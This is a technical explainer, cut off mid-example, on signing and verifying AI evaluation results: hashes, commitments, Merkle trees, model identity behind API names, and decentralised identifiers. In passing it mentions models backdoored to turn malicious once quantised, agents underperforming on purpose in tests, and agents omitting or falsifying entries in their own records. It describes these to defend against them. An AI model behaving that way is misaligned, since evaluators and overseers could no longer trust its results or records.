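# Cryptographically signed reports of AI evaluation results: how they are made, checked and compared with third-party audit

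## What a signed evaluation report is and why anyone wants one

A cryptographically signed evaluation report is a statement of how an AI model performed on a test, with a digital signature attached. The signature lets any reader check which key signed the report and whether the report has changed since. The developer built the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. The evaluator, who may be the developer or an outside body, runs the test and reports the result. Relying parties are the regulators, customers, insurers and others who act on the report. Software companies have signed their updates for decades, but few evaluators sign AI test results.

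### How results reach the public today

Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a long document that comes out with a new model and describes the tests the developer ran. Shorter lists of scores appear on model cards, the information pages that go with downloadable models. Leaderboards rank many models on one benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Outside evaluators post findings on their own websites. In most cases the relying party has to take both the number and the prose that comes with it on trust.

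A published score can come with very little information. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, lets benchmark owners run leaderboards on its site. According to its *Evaluation Results*, an entry needs only a dataset, a task and a value. One example entry gives 0.412 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and nothing else. The dataset version, the date, a link to the logs and notes on the set-up are all optional. The scores on a model card also often come from the model's own author, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*.

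Model cards, papers and evaluation platforms also report different results, with no single source of truth, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026). A reader who finds two scores for one model cannot tell whether the gap comes from a different prompt, a different version of the model or a mistake. Hugging Face now accepts scores from anyone, but model authors can hide them. A common file format makes scores easier to compare, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes one that launched in February 2026 for both developers and outside evaluators. However, the format does not show who filled in the file or whether they did so honestly.

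*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as easy to introduce within a year, but as giving "very little confidence" on their own. One problem is that the party being checked often keeps the record. Chueayen (2026), in *AI Attestation Receipts*, argues that a log controlled by the operator does not let an independent reviewer confirm what happened in an individual AI decision. The same applies to a developer's test logs. Files can also change before they reach the reader. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, states that its current release produces unsigned files that any party handling them could edit.

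A model's name is not firm evidence of which model was tested, because a provider can change the model behind the name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) concludes that the metadata providers supply does not reliably identify the model a tester reached.

### Seven claims in one result

Suppose an evaluator announces that Model M scored 41.2% on GPQA Diamond on 3 March. That sentence contains seven claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

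| Claim | In the example | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports it | This evaluator, and no impostor | A digital signature, and a link between the key and the organisation |
| Which model | These exact weights and settings | A hash of the weights and settings |
| Which test | These questions, prompts and scoring rules | A hash of the test files, or a commitment if they are secret |
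| What the result was | 41.2%, and no later edit | A signature over the figure and the records behind it |
| When | 3 March | An entry in a public log |
| Whether the test ran as described | Model M really gave these answers under these conditions | Secure hardware, a mathematical proof or a repeat of the test |
| Whether the test measures what matters | GPQA Diamond tells the reader something about the risk or skill in question | Expert judgement |

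Signatures and proofs bear on the first six claims, but not on whether the test measures what matters. If an evaluator signs a flawless report on a worthless test, every cryptographic check will still pass. Hugging Face reports that some models that do very well on benchmarks still cannot reliably browse the web or complete multi-step tasks. It acknowledges that more open reporting will not close this gap between benchmark scores and practical ability, or stop developers training on test questions.

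The people who rely on a signed report care about different claims. A customer choosing between two models may only want to know that a favourable score came from the evaluator whose name is on it. A regulator has more reason to ask whether the model on sale is the one that passed. Signing also helps the evaluator, because readers can check a quotation against the signed report and catch anyone who misquotes it. The signature also makes it hard for the evaluator to disown the report later.

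### The hash, the signature, the commitment and the Merkle tree

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same values, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash. A hash of a model's weights therefore identifies one exact set of weights, which the model's name does not. A reader who lacks the weights cannot recompute the hash but can compare it with another one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes hashing a model's weights at training, evaluation and deployment and checking that the values match. A person or hardware that the reader trusts still has to do the hashing.

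To make a digital signature, the evaluator first generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it shares with everyone. Signing combines the private key sk with the report m to give a signature, σ = Sign(sk, m). Any reader can then use the public key pk to compute Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns yes or no. If someone changes 41.2% to 47.2% in the signed file, it returns no. In Chueayen's design for AI decisions, the issuer hashes the request, builds a receipt, puts it into a standard layout and signs it with the Ed25519 signature scheme. Without the standard layout, a single stray space would break the check. A reader who has the public key can verify the receipt offline.

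The signature check ties the report to a key, but the reader needs some other way to learn whose key it is. One option is a decentralised identifier (DID), which resolves to a document listing an organisation's public keys. The check also doesn't show whether the report is true.

A new reporting system has good reason to start with a post-quantum signature, because relying parties may want to check an evaluation report years after its date, and anyone who could break the signature scheme by then could forge old reports. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards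 of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Those standards do not include Ed25519 or ECDSA, two common signature schemes.

A commitment fixes data now without revealing it. Suppose an evaluator wants to prove later that the correct answer to a question was always "B". Publishing the hash of "B" would give the answer away, because anyone could hash A, B, C and D and see which one matches. So the evaluator picks a long random number r, publishes the hash of r and "B" together, and keeps r secret. After the test, the evaluator reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* plans a similar sealed mode, in which the software that runs the test can check expected answers but the team building the agent cannot read them. The plan's stated aim is to make contamination, the leak of test material into development, detectable. That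 seems optimistic, because a commitment keeps the answers out of the test file but cannot show that the team never obtained them elsewhere.

A Merkle tree lets a single hash cover a large set of records. Take four test answers with hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4. The evaluator hashes h1 with h2, hashes h3 with h4, and then hashes those two results together to get the root, which is the only value that needs signing. To prove later that the third answer was in the set, the evaluator shows the answer, h4 and the combined hash of h1 and h2, and the reader recomputes the root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the set. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and eight hashes are enough to prove that any one answer was included. An auditor could pick twenty answers at random and check each against the root without seeing the other 178. The tree does not prove that the evaluator included every run.

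### Three meanings of "attestation"

Writers use "attestation" for three different things. In software security, the word often means just a signed statement. In an Internet-Draft (a proposal anyone may submit to the body that develops internet standards), Sharif defines a "training data attestation" as a signed Merkle root over the hashes of every document in a training set. The strength of such a statement depends on the signer's honesty.

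To hardware engineers, a signed report is a statement that a chip signs about the software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such a system for agencies that use AI to assess funding applications. The processor starts a secure enclave, which is an isolated and encrypted area, and hashes the program, model weights, scoring rubric, prompt template and security settings inside it. It chains these hashes into one measurement, M, and signs M together with a timestamp and a nonce, a number used only once so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new. An independent verifier then compares M with a manifest that the agency published in advance. The reader relies more on the chip's manufacturer than on the agency.

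In accounting, which used the term earlier, an attestation is a formal opinion by an independent professional who has examined evidence about someone else's claim. Companies that sell AI services often advertise attestations of this kind about their security controls. These attestations don't need cryptography and belong with third-party audit.

A single phrase can combine these meanings. Sharif's "deployment attestation", for example, is a signed record that contains a hardware attestation. When a developer announces "attested" results, a relying party should therefore ask who or what signed them and what the signer checked before signing.

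### Where practice stands

Calls for checkable claims predate most of these designs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that ethics principles were not enough and that developers should make "verifiable claims", which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. This standard was deliberately looser than mathematical proof. The report's ten recommendations covered institutions, software and hardware, and included work on third-party auditing, audit trails and secure chips for machine learning. None proposed signing evaluation results, though they included several components of such a system. The report also warned that not all important claims can be verified, and that oversight bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

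Six years later, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, including capability-evaluation reporting. It based the ratings on what four vendors (Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) documented about their products as of May 2026. Each mechanism received one of four grades: currently deployable, near-term (about two to three years away), requires research and development (about five to ten years), or speculative. Where the evidence left doubt between two grades, Ansari chose the more cautious one.

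Ansari grades ordinary descriptive evaluation reports as currently deployable and cryptographically attestable results as requiring research and development. Ansari finds that all four vendors in the sample provide descriptive reports and none provides attestable results. The finding that all four provide descriptive reports is shaky, because the paper's detailed entry names only three vendors and its evidence tables have no entry for Anthropic under evaluation reporting. The products counted are also tools that customers use to test models, not the system cards in which developers report on their own models. OpenAI had scheduled its tool to shut down on 30 November 2026.

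The ratings are largely one person's judgement. Ansari searched the vendors' documents by keyword and did not read them in full; Amazon's guide alone runs to about 4,800 pages. An engineer who had not seen Ansari's grades also graded seven of the twenty mechanisms. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari cautions that changing a single grade would move the higher figure by about 0.13. The seven mechanisms did not include evaluation reporting, so nobody has cross-checked its split rating.

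Signed results already exist in modest forms outside those four vendors. Hugging Face's leaderboard entries can carry a token, which its documentation describes as "cryptographic proof of auditable evaluation". A valid token earns a "verified" badge and means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service. The company's announcement also presents the badge as proof that others can reproduce the result, which does not follow from where the test ran. The software company Akka sells a tool for red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its flaws. According to Akka's *Signed evidence*, every run produces a signed bundle with the outcome of each attempt, the dataset version, a build identifier and the model's name. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* documents a small tool with separate commands to attest, sign and verify a test run.

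These products suggest that five to ten years is too pessimistic for the signature itself. Two of Ansari's four vendors, Anthropic and Google, already sign their models' intermediate reasoning at scale, so that their systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. It is still hard to prove to an outsider that a particular closed model produced the answers behind the score. Ansari treats the techniques for this separately, and grades secure enclaves as near-term and mathematical proofs of a model's computation as still needing research.

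## Writing down exactly what was tested

A signature protects only what is in the signed file, so the evaluator first has to decide what to write down. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 unpublished prompts, each asking for help that Model M's developer says the model should refuse. The evaluator sends each prompt to the model once, and 37 replies give the forbidden help, a violation rate of 3.7%. The same prompts could give a very different figure with another system prompt, a compressed copy of the model or a more lenient grader. A reader who sees only "Model M: 3.7%" can't tell which system prompt, version of the model or grader the evaluator used.

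### The weights and their compressed copies

An evaluator who has the weights can hash them, but a model's folder also contains a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. Changing either can alter the model's answers without changing the hash of the weights. The model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) covers these files too, by listing every file with its own hash and signing the whole list. An evaluator can put the full list in the report, or only the list's hash.

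Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes hashing each layer separately and joining the hashes in a Merkle tree when a model is so large that a single hash is impractical. The root of that tree differs from a plain hash of the same weights, so two correct reports on identical models could appear to disagree. Sharif's record has a field for the hashing method, and an evaluation report needs one too.

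Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and on cheaper hardware. The quantised copy has a different hash and may behave differently. If the report leaves out the quantisation, a developer can test the full-precision model and sell the quantised one under the same name. Quantisation also creates a security risk. Sharif cites research in which attackers built models that looked harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7%.

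Sharif addresses this with a signed record that links the two copies. It contains both hashes, the quantisation method, a hash of the tool used and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors in one layer may point to tampering. Small errors in every layer would not prove that both copies refuse the same requests, so it is safer to test the copy that customers will use.

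### When the evaluator has only a name

Many commercial models are available only through an API, so the evaluator never sees the weights and can record only the model's name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* explains why a claim about that name may not always refer to the same model. The paper treats the name as an identifier, i, and defines a resolution, r, as a mapping from identifiers to configurations. A configuration includes anything that may materially affect the behavior under test, such as the weights, system prompts, safety filters, serving software and hardware.

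The resolution is stable for i over a context C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every observation c in C. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. A claim is "bound" if the name resolves to a configuration and the resolution is stable over the context in which people will use the claim, and "unbound" otherwise.

In the example, "Model M breaks its rules on 3.7% of these prompts" means both that some configuration produced 37 violations and that people who later use the name Model M will reach that same configuration. If the second part is false, the 3.7% may still be a true result, but nobody can use that name to find the system it describes.

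This can happen without deceit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The model kept its name, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Authorities in Europe and the United States intervened after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. According to the paper, it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the fix.

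A claim that is not tied to a specific model and test method is hard to reuse. A researcher who repeats the test and gets 6% cannot tell whether the first result was wrong, the method differed or the model changed. An auditor who examined a model before release cannot confirm that the public version is the one that passed. Customers who use an open-weight model through another hosting company cannot confirm that it is the version that was tested, because the host may have quantised or otherwise altered it.

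The paper tests whether a provider's own metadata can solve the problem. OpenAI's API has returned a field called system_fingerprint, which the company's documentation describes as identifying the configuration behind each response. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these values, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt with the same settings from one US account, in batches of 100 requests, so that only the date varied on their side.

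| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Model names that end in a date refer to snapshots, which OpenAI presents as fixed versions. But even the most stable snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints in two months.

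The paper's evidence does not quite support its conclusion that none of the six names resolves stably enough to support an evaluation claim. By the paper's definition, a resolution fails only when one name leads to *materially* different configurations. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, so a new value might reflect a different server or a software update that leaves the answers unchanged. The paper reports no comparison of answers across fingerprints.

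But the values are not random. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name points to that snapshot. The other two gpt-4o snapshots shared none with any other name. The fingerprint therefore seems to track both the model and the system serving it. An evaluator cannot use it to tie a claim to one configuration, but the experiment does not show that OpenAI changed any weights. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API omits it.

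For an API model, the evaluator should record the served model name, the start and end times, the region, the account type and any identifiers returned with the answers. The evaluator can also ask the developer for a hash of the weights, as long as the report labels it as the developer's statement. Proving that the served model matches that hash requires other tools, such as secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs.

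### Settings that change the answer

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message. If the report left it out, a developer could test the model with a strict prompt telling it to refuse anything doubtful, then sell the model without that prompt. If the system prompt is a trade secret, the report can instead contain a cryptographic commitment to it, which the developer can open later for a regulator.

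Safeguards are separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. Customers would probably see fewer than the 37 violations if the test was run with safeguards off, while anyone who obtained the weights alone would probably see more if it was run with them on. Both tests are useful, but readers can confuse them if the report doesn't state whether safeguards were on. Counting blocked requests separately from the model's own refusals also helps, because a developer can switch off a filter without changing the model.

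Tools and scaffolding matter most in tests of what a model can do. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model plan, call tools and try again after an error. A model that fails a hacking task in a single reply may complete it with a command line and a hundred steps. If the report omits the scaffolding, readers may blame the model for failures caused by a weak set-up. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, shows in its *Eval Set Config Reference* how an evaluator can record much of this automatically. Each METR run starts from a configuration file that can list the tasks, models, extra software packages and code repositories. Each package entry should include a version number, or the same file could install different code a month later.

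The sampling settings control how the model picks its words. For example, a higher temperature makes the answers more varied. The number of attempts per prompt can matter even more. If each attempt at each prompt had an independent 3.7% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in ten attempts at a prompt would be 1 − 0.963¹⁰, or about 31%. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but readers can't properly interpret a rate of 3.7% without knowing how many attempts the model had at each prompt.

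### Committing to a secret test set

Without a fixed test set, an evaluator could drop awkward prompts after seeing the answers, or swap in easier ones. Publishing the prompts would prevent this, but developers could then train on them. With a cryptographic commitment, the evaluator can fix the prompts without revealing them.

For each prompt pᵢ, the evaluator picks a random 256-bit number sᵢ, called a salt, and computes the hash H(sᵢ ‖ pᵢ), where ‖ means joining the two end to end. The evaluator builds a Merkle tree from the 1,000 hashes and publishes the root before the test begins. To reveal one prompt later, the evaluator hands over the prompt, its salt and the other hashes needed to recompute the root.

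The salt prevents a prompt from being guessed from its hash, just as the random number does for a multiple-choice answer. A prompt such as "How do I pick a lock?" is harder to guess than one letter out of four, but without a salt, a developer could hash millions of likely questions from public jailbreak collections or its own customer logs and look for a match. An ordinary graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second. Publishing only the root hides the individual hashes at first, but every later proof includes the hash of a neighbouring prompt.

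Each prompt needs its own salt. If all 1,000 shared one, revealing a single prompt would expose the salt and leave the other 999 open to guessing. The evaluator can derive every salt from one secret key and the prompt's number, so it has only one value to guard. If it lost the key, it could no longer open the commitment.

A commitment does not keep the prompts secret once the evaluator sends them through the developer's API, because they can end up in the developer's logs. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* warns that a provider could learn a tester's methods this way and tune its model to pass. To check whether a model has changed, the paper suggests using a public set of prompts that anyone can rerun and a private set that the tester regularly replaces. An evaluator who plans to retest Model M could likewise hold back some prompts from the first run.

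### The code, the grader and the transcripts

The report should identify the exact version of the test code, because that code controls how prompts reach the model, what happens when a request fails and how replies are scored. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, identifies each saved version by a hash of its contents. Only the hash is safe to cite, because branch names point to newer versions as the code changes, and people can move or delete tags.

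The grader is the person or program that decides whether a reply is a violation. In large tests it is often another AI model, and METR's configuration file has a separate entry for models that do the scoring. A grading model must be identified as precisely as the model under test, so the report needs the same fields for it, along with the instructions it followed. When violations are rare, even a small grading error rate can badly distort the result. If the grader caught every real violation but also wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, about 20 of the 37 reported violations would be false alarms, and the true rate would be about 1.7%.

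Readers can check the grading only if the evaluator keeps the raw transcripts. Each transcript should include the prompt, the full reply, any tool calls, the time and the grader's verdict. Many will contain sensitive material, so the evaluator can put them in a second Merkle tree, again with a salt for each, and sign only the root.

Proving that one transcript belongs to the set takes little data beyond the transcript itself. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes and 1,000 is less than 2¹⁰, so at most ten levels separate a transcript from the root. The evaluator supplies the transcript, its salt, its position and one neighbouring hash per level. Ten hashes of 32 bytes each come to 320 bytes, even if the transcript runs to several megabytes.

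This makes spot checks practical, as long as the reader chooses which transcripts to see. Suppose 50 of the 963 replies marked harmless were actually violations. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

The root is useless if the evaluator deletes the files it was computed from. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) recommends keeping records of AI agents' sessions for at least 12 months. The files for an evaluation report may need to be kept longer, because people could rely on the report for as long as the model is on sale.

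### The result and its uncertainty

The report should give the counts as well as the rate. If 60 of the 1,000 requests had failed and the evaluator had dropped them without saying so, 37 violations would be 3.9% of the remaining 940 instead of 3.7% of the full 1,000. A reader who saw only the percentage would not know that requests had been dropped.

The record should also include a confidence interval to show how much the figure could vary by chance. For 37 violations out of 1,000, the 95% interval is about 2.7% to 5.1% by the Wilson method, a standard formula that works well for small percentages. A simpler textbook formula gives 2.5% to 4.9%, so the record should name the method. Without an interval, a rival model with 45 violations would look clearly worse, although chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Some testing software already reports uncertainty. For example, NVIDIA's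 *Evaluation Output* lists a standard deviation and a standard error beside the score.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which prompts the evaluator chose, and it assumes that they are a random sample of the requests that matter. It does not account for a biased grader or a model that changed during the test.

A short record for the example might look like this, with invented hashes cut to six characters:

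```json
{
  "model": {
    "served_name": "model-m-2026-02-20",
    "weights_hash": "9f2c41...",
    "hash_method": "sha256 of file list",
    "weights_hash_source": "developer",
    "quantisation": "8-bit",
    "system_prompt_commitment": "41d07a...",
    "safeguards": "on",
    "tools_and_scaffolding": "none"
  },
  "run": {
    "start": "2026-03-03T09:00Z",
    "end": "2026-03-03T11:40Z",
    "access": "public API, EU region, standard account",
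    "temperature": 1.0,
    "max_tokens": 2048,
    "attempts_per_prompt": 1
  },
  "test": {
    "prompts": 1000,
    "prompts_root": "c81e5b...",
    "code_version": "7be90d...",
    "grader": "model-g-2026-01-15",
    "grader_instructions_hash": "b3396e..."
  },
  "transcripts_root": "e05a77...",
  "result": {
    "completed": 1000,
    "failed_requests": 0,
    "blocked_by_safeguards": 212,
    "violations": 37,
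    "rate": 0.037,
    "interval_95": [0.027, 0.051],
    "interval_method": "Wilson"
  }
}
```

The weights hash, whose origin is given in the weights_hash_source field, is the weakest point in the record. The developer supplied it, so the evaluator can't vouch for it as it can for the prompts, the code and the count.

### Formats for the record

Other people's software can read a report like this only if it follows an agreed format. Four existing formats cover parts of what the report needs. The *Statement layer specification* comes from in-toto, a project that secures the software supply chain. Sharif's Internet-Draft covers a model from training to its individual answers, and the draft from Birkholz and colleagues covers transcripts of AI agents at work. *TRACE v0.1* describes hardware-backed records of how an agent ran.

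| Format | What it records | Field for evaluation results | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Signed statements about files | Yes, for passed and failed tests, but not for a rate or interval | Established open-source project |
| Sharif | Training data, weights, quantisation, deployment and outputs | No | Individual draft with an expiry date of 2 October 2026 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | An agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning and events | No, but users can add fields | Individual draft, updated 31 August 2026 |
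| *TRACE v0.1* | Model, hardware, policy and tool use | None in its sample record | Early specification under the Linux Foundation |

in-toto comes closest. Each statement has a subject, which is the file it concerns, and a predicate, which holds the claim about that file. in-toto already has a predicate for test results, with an overall result, the configuration and lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. The example would become 963 passed tests and 37 failed ones. The rate and its interval would need a new predicate type, which the in-toto project allows people to propose. The format is already in wide use: PyPI, the main public library of Python software, publishes in-toto statements for packages, including TRACE's own.

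The subject is harder to record because in-toto requires a hash for it and matches subjects by hash alone. An evaluator who knows a model only by its API name has no hash of the model to enter. The evaluator could make the transcript file the subject and put the model's name in the predicate, but a search for statements about the model's weights would then miss the report.

Neither of the two Internet-Drafts is a standard, though both list "Standards Track" as their intended status. Drafts that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has adopted usually have names beginning with "draft-ietf", but these two have their authors' surnames in place of "ietf". In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz and colleagues listed the lack of any IETF standard for agent conversation records as the gap they hoped to fill.

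Sharif's draft would still help evaluators if providers adopted it. The provider would sign every answer along with hashes of the request, the answer and the deployed weights. An evaluator who collected 1,000 such answers could show that the provider had tied each one to a particular set of weights, and the provider could not easily deny it. The weights hash would remain the provider's claim unless hardware confirmed it.

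The format from Birkholz and colleagues is better suited to recording transcripts than results. It can record messages, tool calls, tool results, system events and reasoning, including reasoning that a provider has encrypted and the evaluator cannot read. It identifies the model only by the provider's name for it, so the identity problem remains. One intended use is to compare an agent's records from testing and normal use to detect whether it deliberately underperforms in tests. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries, which is a good reason for the evaluator's software to do the recording.

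TRACE has the strongest institutional backing. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would govern the specification, which the security company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, hosts the technical work. Version 0.1 is a draft, and later changes may break existing software, though Poireault (2026) calls TRACE an open standard in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. Its Python package had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that count can include automated installations and does not measure how many organisations use it.

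TRACE's sample record lists a hash of the weights for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not publish those weights, so a real hash would have to come from Anthropic or a company that hosts the model. The sample also has an "appraisal" field with the value "affirming". This is a verifier's judgement of the evidence about how the agent ran, but a reader could easily mistake it for a test score.

An evaluator could also issue the record as a verifiable credential, a general format for signed statements.

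Hugging Face's result files have a field for evaluation scores. A score gets a "verified" badge through a token called verifyToken, which requires running the evaluation on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source testing tool. For readers who trust Hugging Face, this is good evidence that the score was not made up. However, Hugging Face's guide does not explain what the token contains or how an outsider could check it independently. The file also has no required fields for the weights hash, system prompt, safeguards or sampling settings, so readers may still not know exactly what Hugging Face ran, even when the score is verified.

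The field has changed meaning over time. In an earlier notice to model owners, *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, Hugging Face used the token to mark scores from its own automatic evaluator. EvalEval's "verified" checkmark shows that a result came from the named organisation's Hugging Face account, but it is no evidence of how the organisation ran the test.

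## Showing who signed: keys, decentralised identifiers and credentials

Suppose the evaluator signs its record of 37 violations in 1,000 prompts. An impostor can make a new key pair in under a second, write a record with 12 violations under the evaluator's name, and sign it with the new key. Both signatures pass the check, so the reader needs another way to tell which key is the evaluator's. Identifiers and certificates help link a key to an organisation. The reader also needs to know whether the evaluator can test AI models competently, and credentials let another organisation vouch for that.

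### How a decentralised identifier works

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's standards, designed decentralised identifiers (DIDs) so that people and organisations could create their own identifiers without asking a central registry. A DID is a line of text in three parts. In did:web:evaluator.example, "did" marks the type of identifier, "web" names the method and "evaluator.example" identifies the evaluator. A method is a set of rules for creating, looking up, changing and retiring a DID.

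Looking up a DID is called resolution. A program called a resolver takes the DID and returns a DID document, which lists public keys and what each one is for. A trimmed example, with an invented key, might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "did:web:evaluator.example",
  "assertionMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:evaluator.example#reports-2026",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:evaluator.example",
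    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk..."
  }]
}
```

Keys listed under "assertionMethod" are for signing statements, such as evaluation reports, and keys listed under "authentication" are for logging in to other systems. If the evaluator uses different keys for each purpose, someone who steals a login key cannot use it to sign a report that passes a careful check.

To rotate a key, the evaluator adds a new one to its DID document and stops signing with the old one. The DID stays the same, so contracts and credentials that mention it still work. Revoking a key is harder, because the evaluator may have signed genuine reports with it. W3C's *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* explains that revocation need not invalidate earlier signatures, as long as the reader can be sure when the report was signed and can see the DID document as it stood then. Otherwise a thief could use a revoked key to sign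 a backdated report, so signed reports also need trustworthy timestamps.

Some methods return only the current document. If the evaluator deletes an old key from it, every report signed with that key stops passing the check. An evaluator using such a method should keep its retired public keys listed and destroy the matching private keys.

A DID has limits that no DID method removes. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) points out that cryptography cannot reveal whether a thief has copied a key or the owner has handed it to someone else. It gives the example of a sole trader who incorporates the business and keeps its DID, although the business is now a different legal entity. Similarly, a developer could buy an evaluator and go on signing with its keys. Anyone can also create as many DIDs as they like, so a developer could quickly invent several supposedly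 independent evaluators.

Version 1.1 is not yet a finished standard. In March 2026, W3C made it a Candidate Recommendation, a stage for testing with real software. It cannot advance until a companion specification on resolution passes its own tests, and that specification reached the same stage only in August, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026).

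### Four methods and how they fail

The choice of method decides whom the reader has to trust.

| Method | What the reader relies on | Can the key change? | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | The key alone | No | The owner cannot cancel a stolen key |
| did:web | The domain name, its security certificate and the web server | Yes, but with no history | An intruder on the server swaps the key |
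| did:webvh | A chain of signed changes, which a web server delivers | Yes, with a history | The server hides the latest changes |
| did:ethr | The Ethereum blockchain and whatever service reads it | Yes, with a history | The reading service gives a false answer |

A did:key identifier is the public key itself in encoded form, so a resolver can work offline, but changing the key changes the identifier. The W3C Credentials Community Group, which wrote the specification, strongly discourages using did:key for anything that lasts weeks or months. The specification's list of supported key types includes no post-quantum ones. An evaluator that started with did:key could not later move to a post-quantum signature and keep the same identifier.

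A did:web identifier points to a file called did.json on the evaluator's website. This suits readers who already know the evaluator's domain name, but security depends on the authority that issued the site's certificate and on the server's administrator, according to Trust Over IP's *Announcing Public Review of the did:webs Method Specification* (2023). The did:web specification from the W3C Credentials Community Group leaves control over who can change the file to the site's owner. An intruder could replace the key for an hour, show a customer a false report that passes the check, and then restore the original file. The owner deactivates the DID by removing the file, but readers can then no longer look up the key needed to check old reports. If the domain lapses, its next owner can publish new keys under the same DID.

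The did:webvh method adds a verifiable history to did:web. In *The did:webvh DID Method*, Curran, Jordan and colleagues describe a log with one entry for each version of the DID document. Each entry contains a hash that links it to the previous entry, and the owner signs each entry with an update key. The DID itself includes a hash of the first entry. An intruder who takes over the website cannot start a new history under the same DID because the hash would not match. The intruder also cannot add to the existing history without an update key.

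The owner can also publish the hash of the next update key and keep that key offline. Someone who steals the current update key then can't take over the DID. This does not protect the separate key that signs reports, which a thief could use until the evaluator removed it from the DID document.

The main weakness is that a server can deliver a copy of the log without its latest entries, so a cancelled key still looks valid. Curran and colleagues recommend that resolvers remember the newest version they have seen, and they allow for "watchers", outside parties that keep copies. The dates in the log are also only the owner's claims.

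The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, announced the release of did:webvh version 1.0, with three complete implementations, in *DIF celebrates v1.0 release of did:webvh, with 3 complete implementations*. A proposal on a site run by UNICC, the United Nations' computing centre, would add guidance on did:webvh to a UN specification for supply-chain credentials that currently refers to did:web.

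Many of the earliest methods, including did:ethr, used blockchains, according to cheqd, a company that sells identity services. The owner of a did:ethr identifier changes its keys by sending a transaction to a shared program on Ethereum. Thousands of computers hold copies of the record, so no single web host can rewrite it. But each change requires a fee, and a reader who doesn't run one of those computers has to trust a service that does. The identifier is also a string of characters that readers wouldn't recognise as the evaluator's.

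An evaluator can reduce this last problem by linking its DID and its domain name in both directions. Under a draft from the IETF (2025), the DID document names the domain and a record in the domain name system names the DID, so a forger would need to control both.

### Credentials

Evidence that a DID's owner is good at testing models has to come from someone else. W3C's Verifiable Credentials Data Model 2.0, which became a standard in May 2025, provides a common format for such statements. An accreditation body (the issuer) would sign a statement about the evaluator, the evaluator (the holder) would keep it, and the relying party (the verifier) would check it. The verifier does not have to contact the issuer directly (Mazzocca, Acar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*).

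An invented credential, without a few lines that the standard also requires, might look like this:

```json
{
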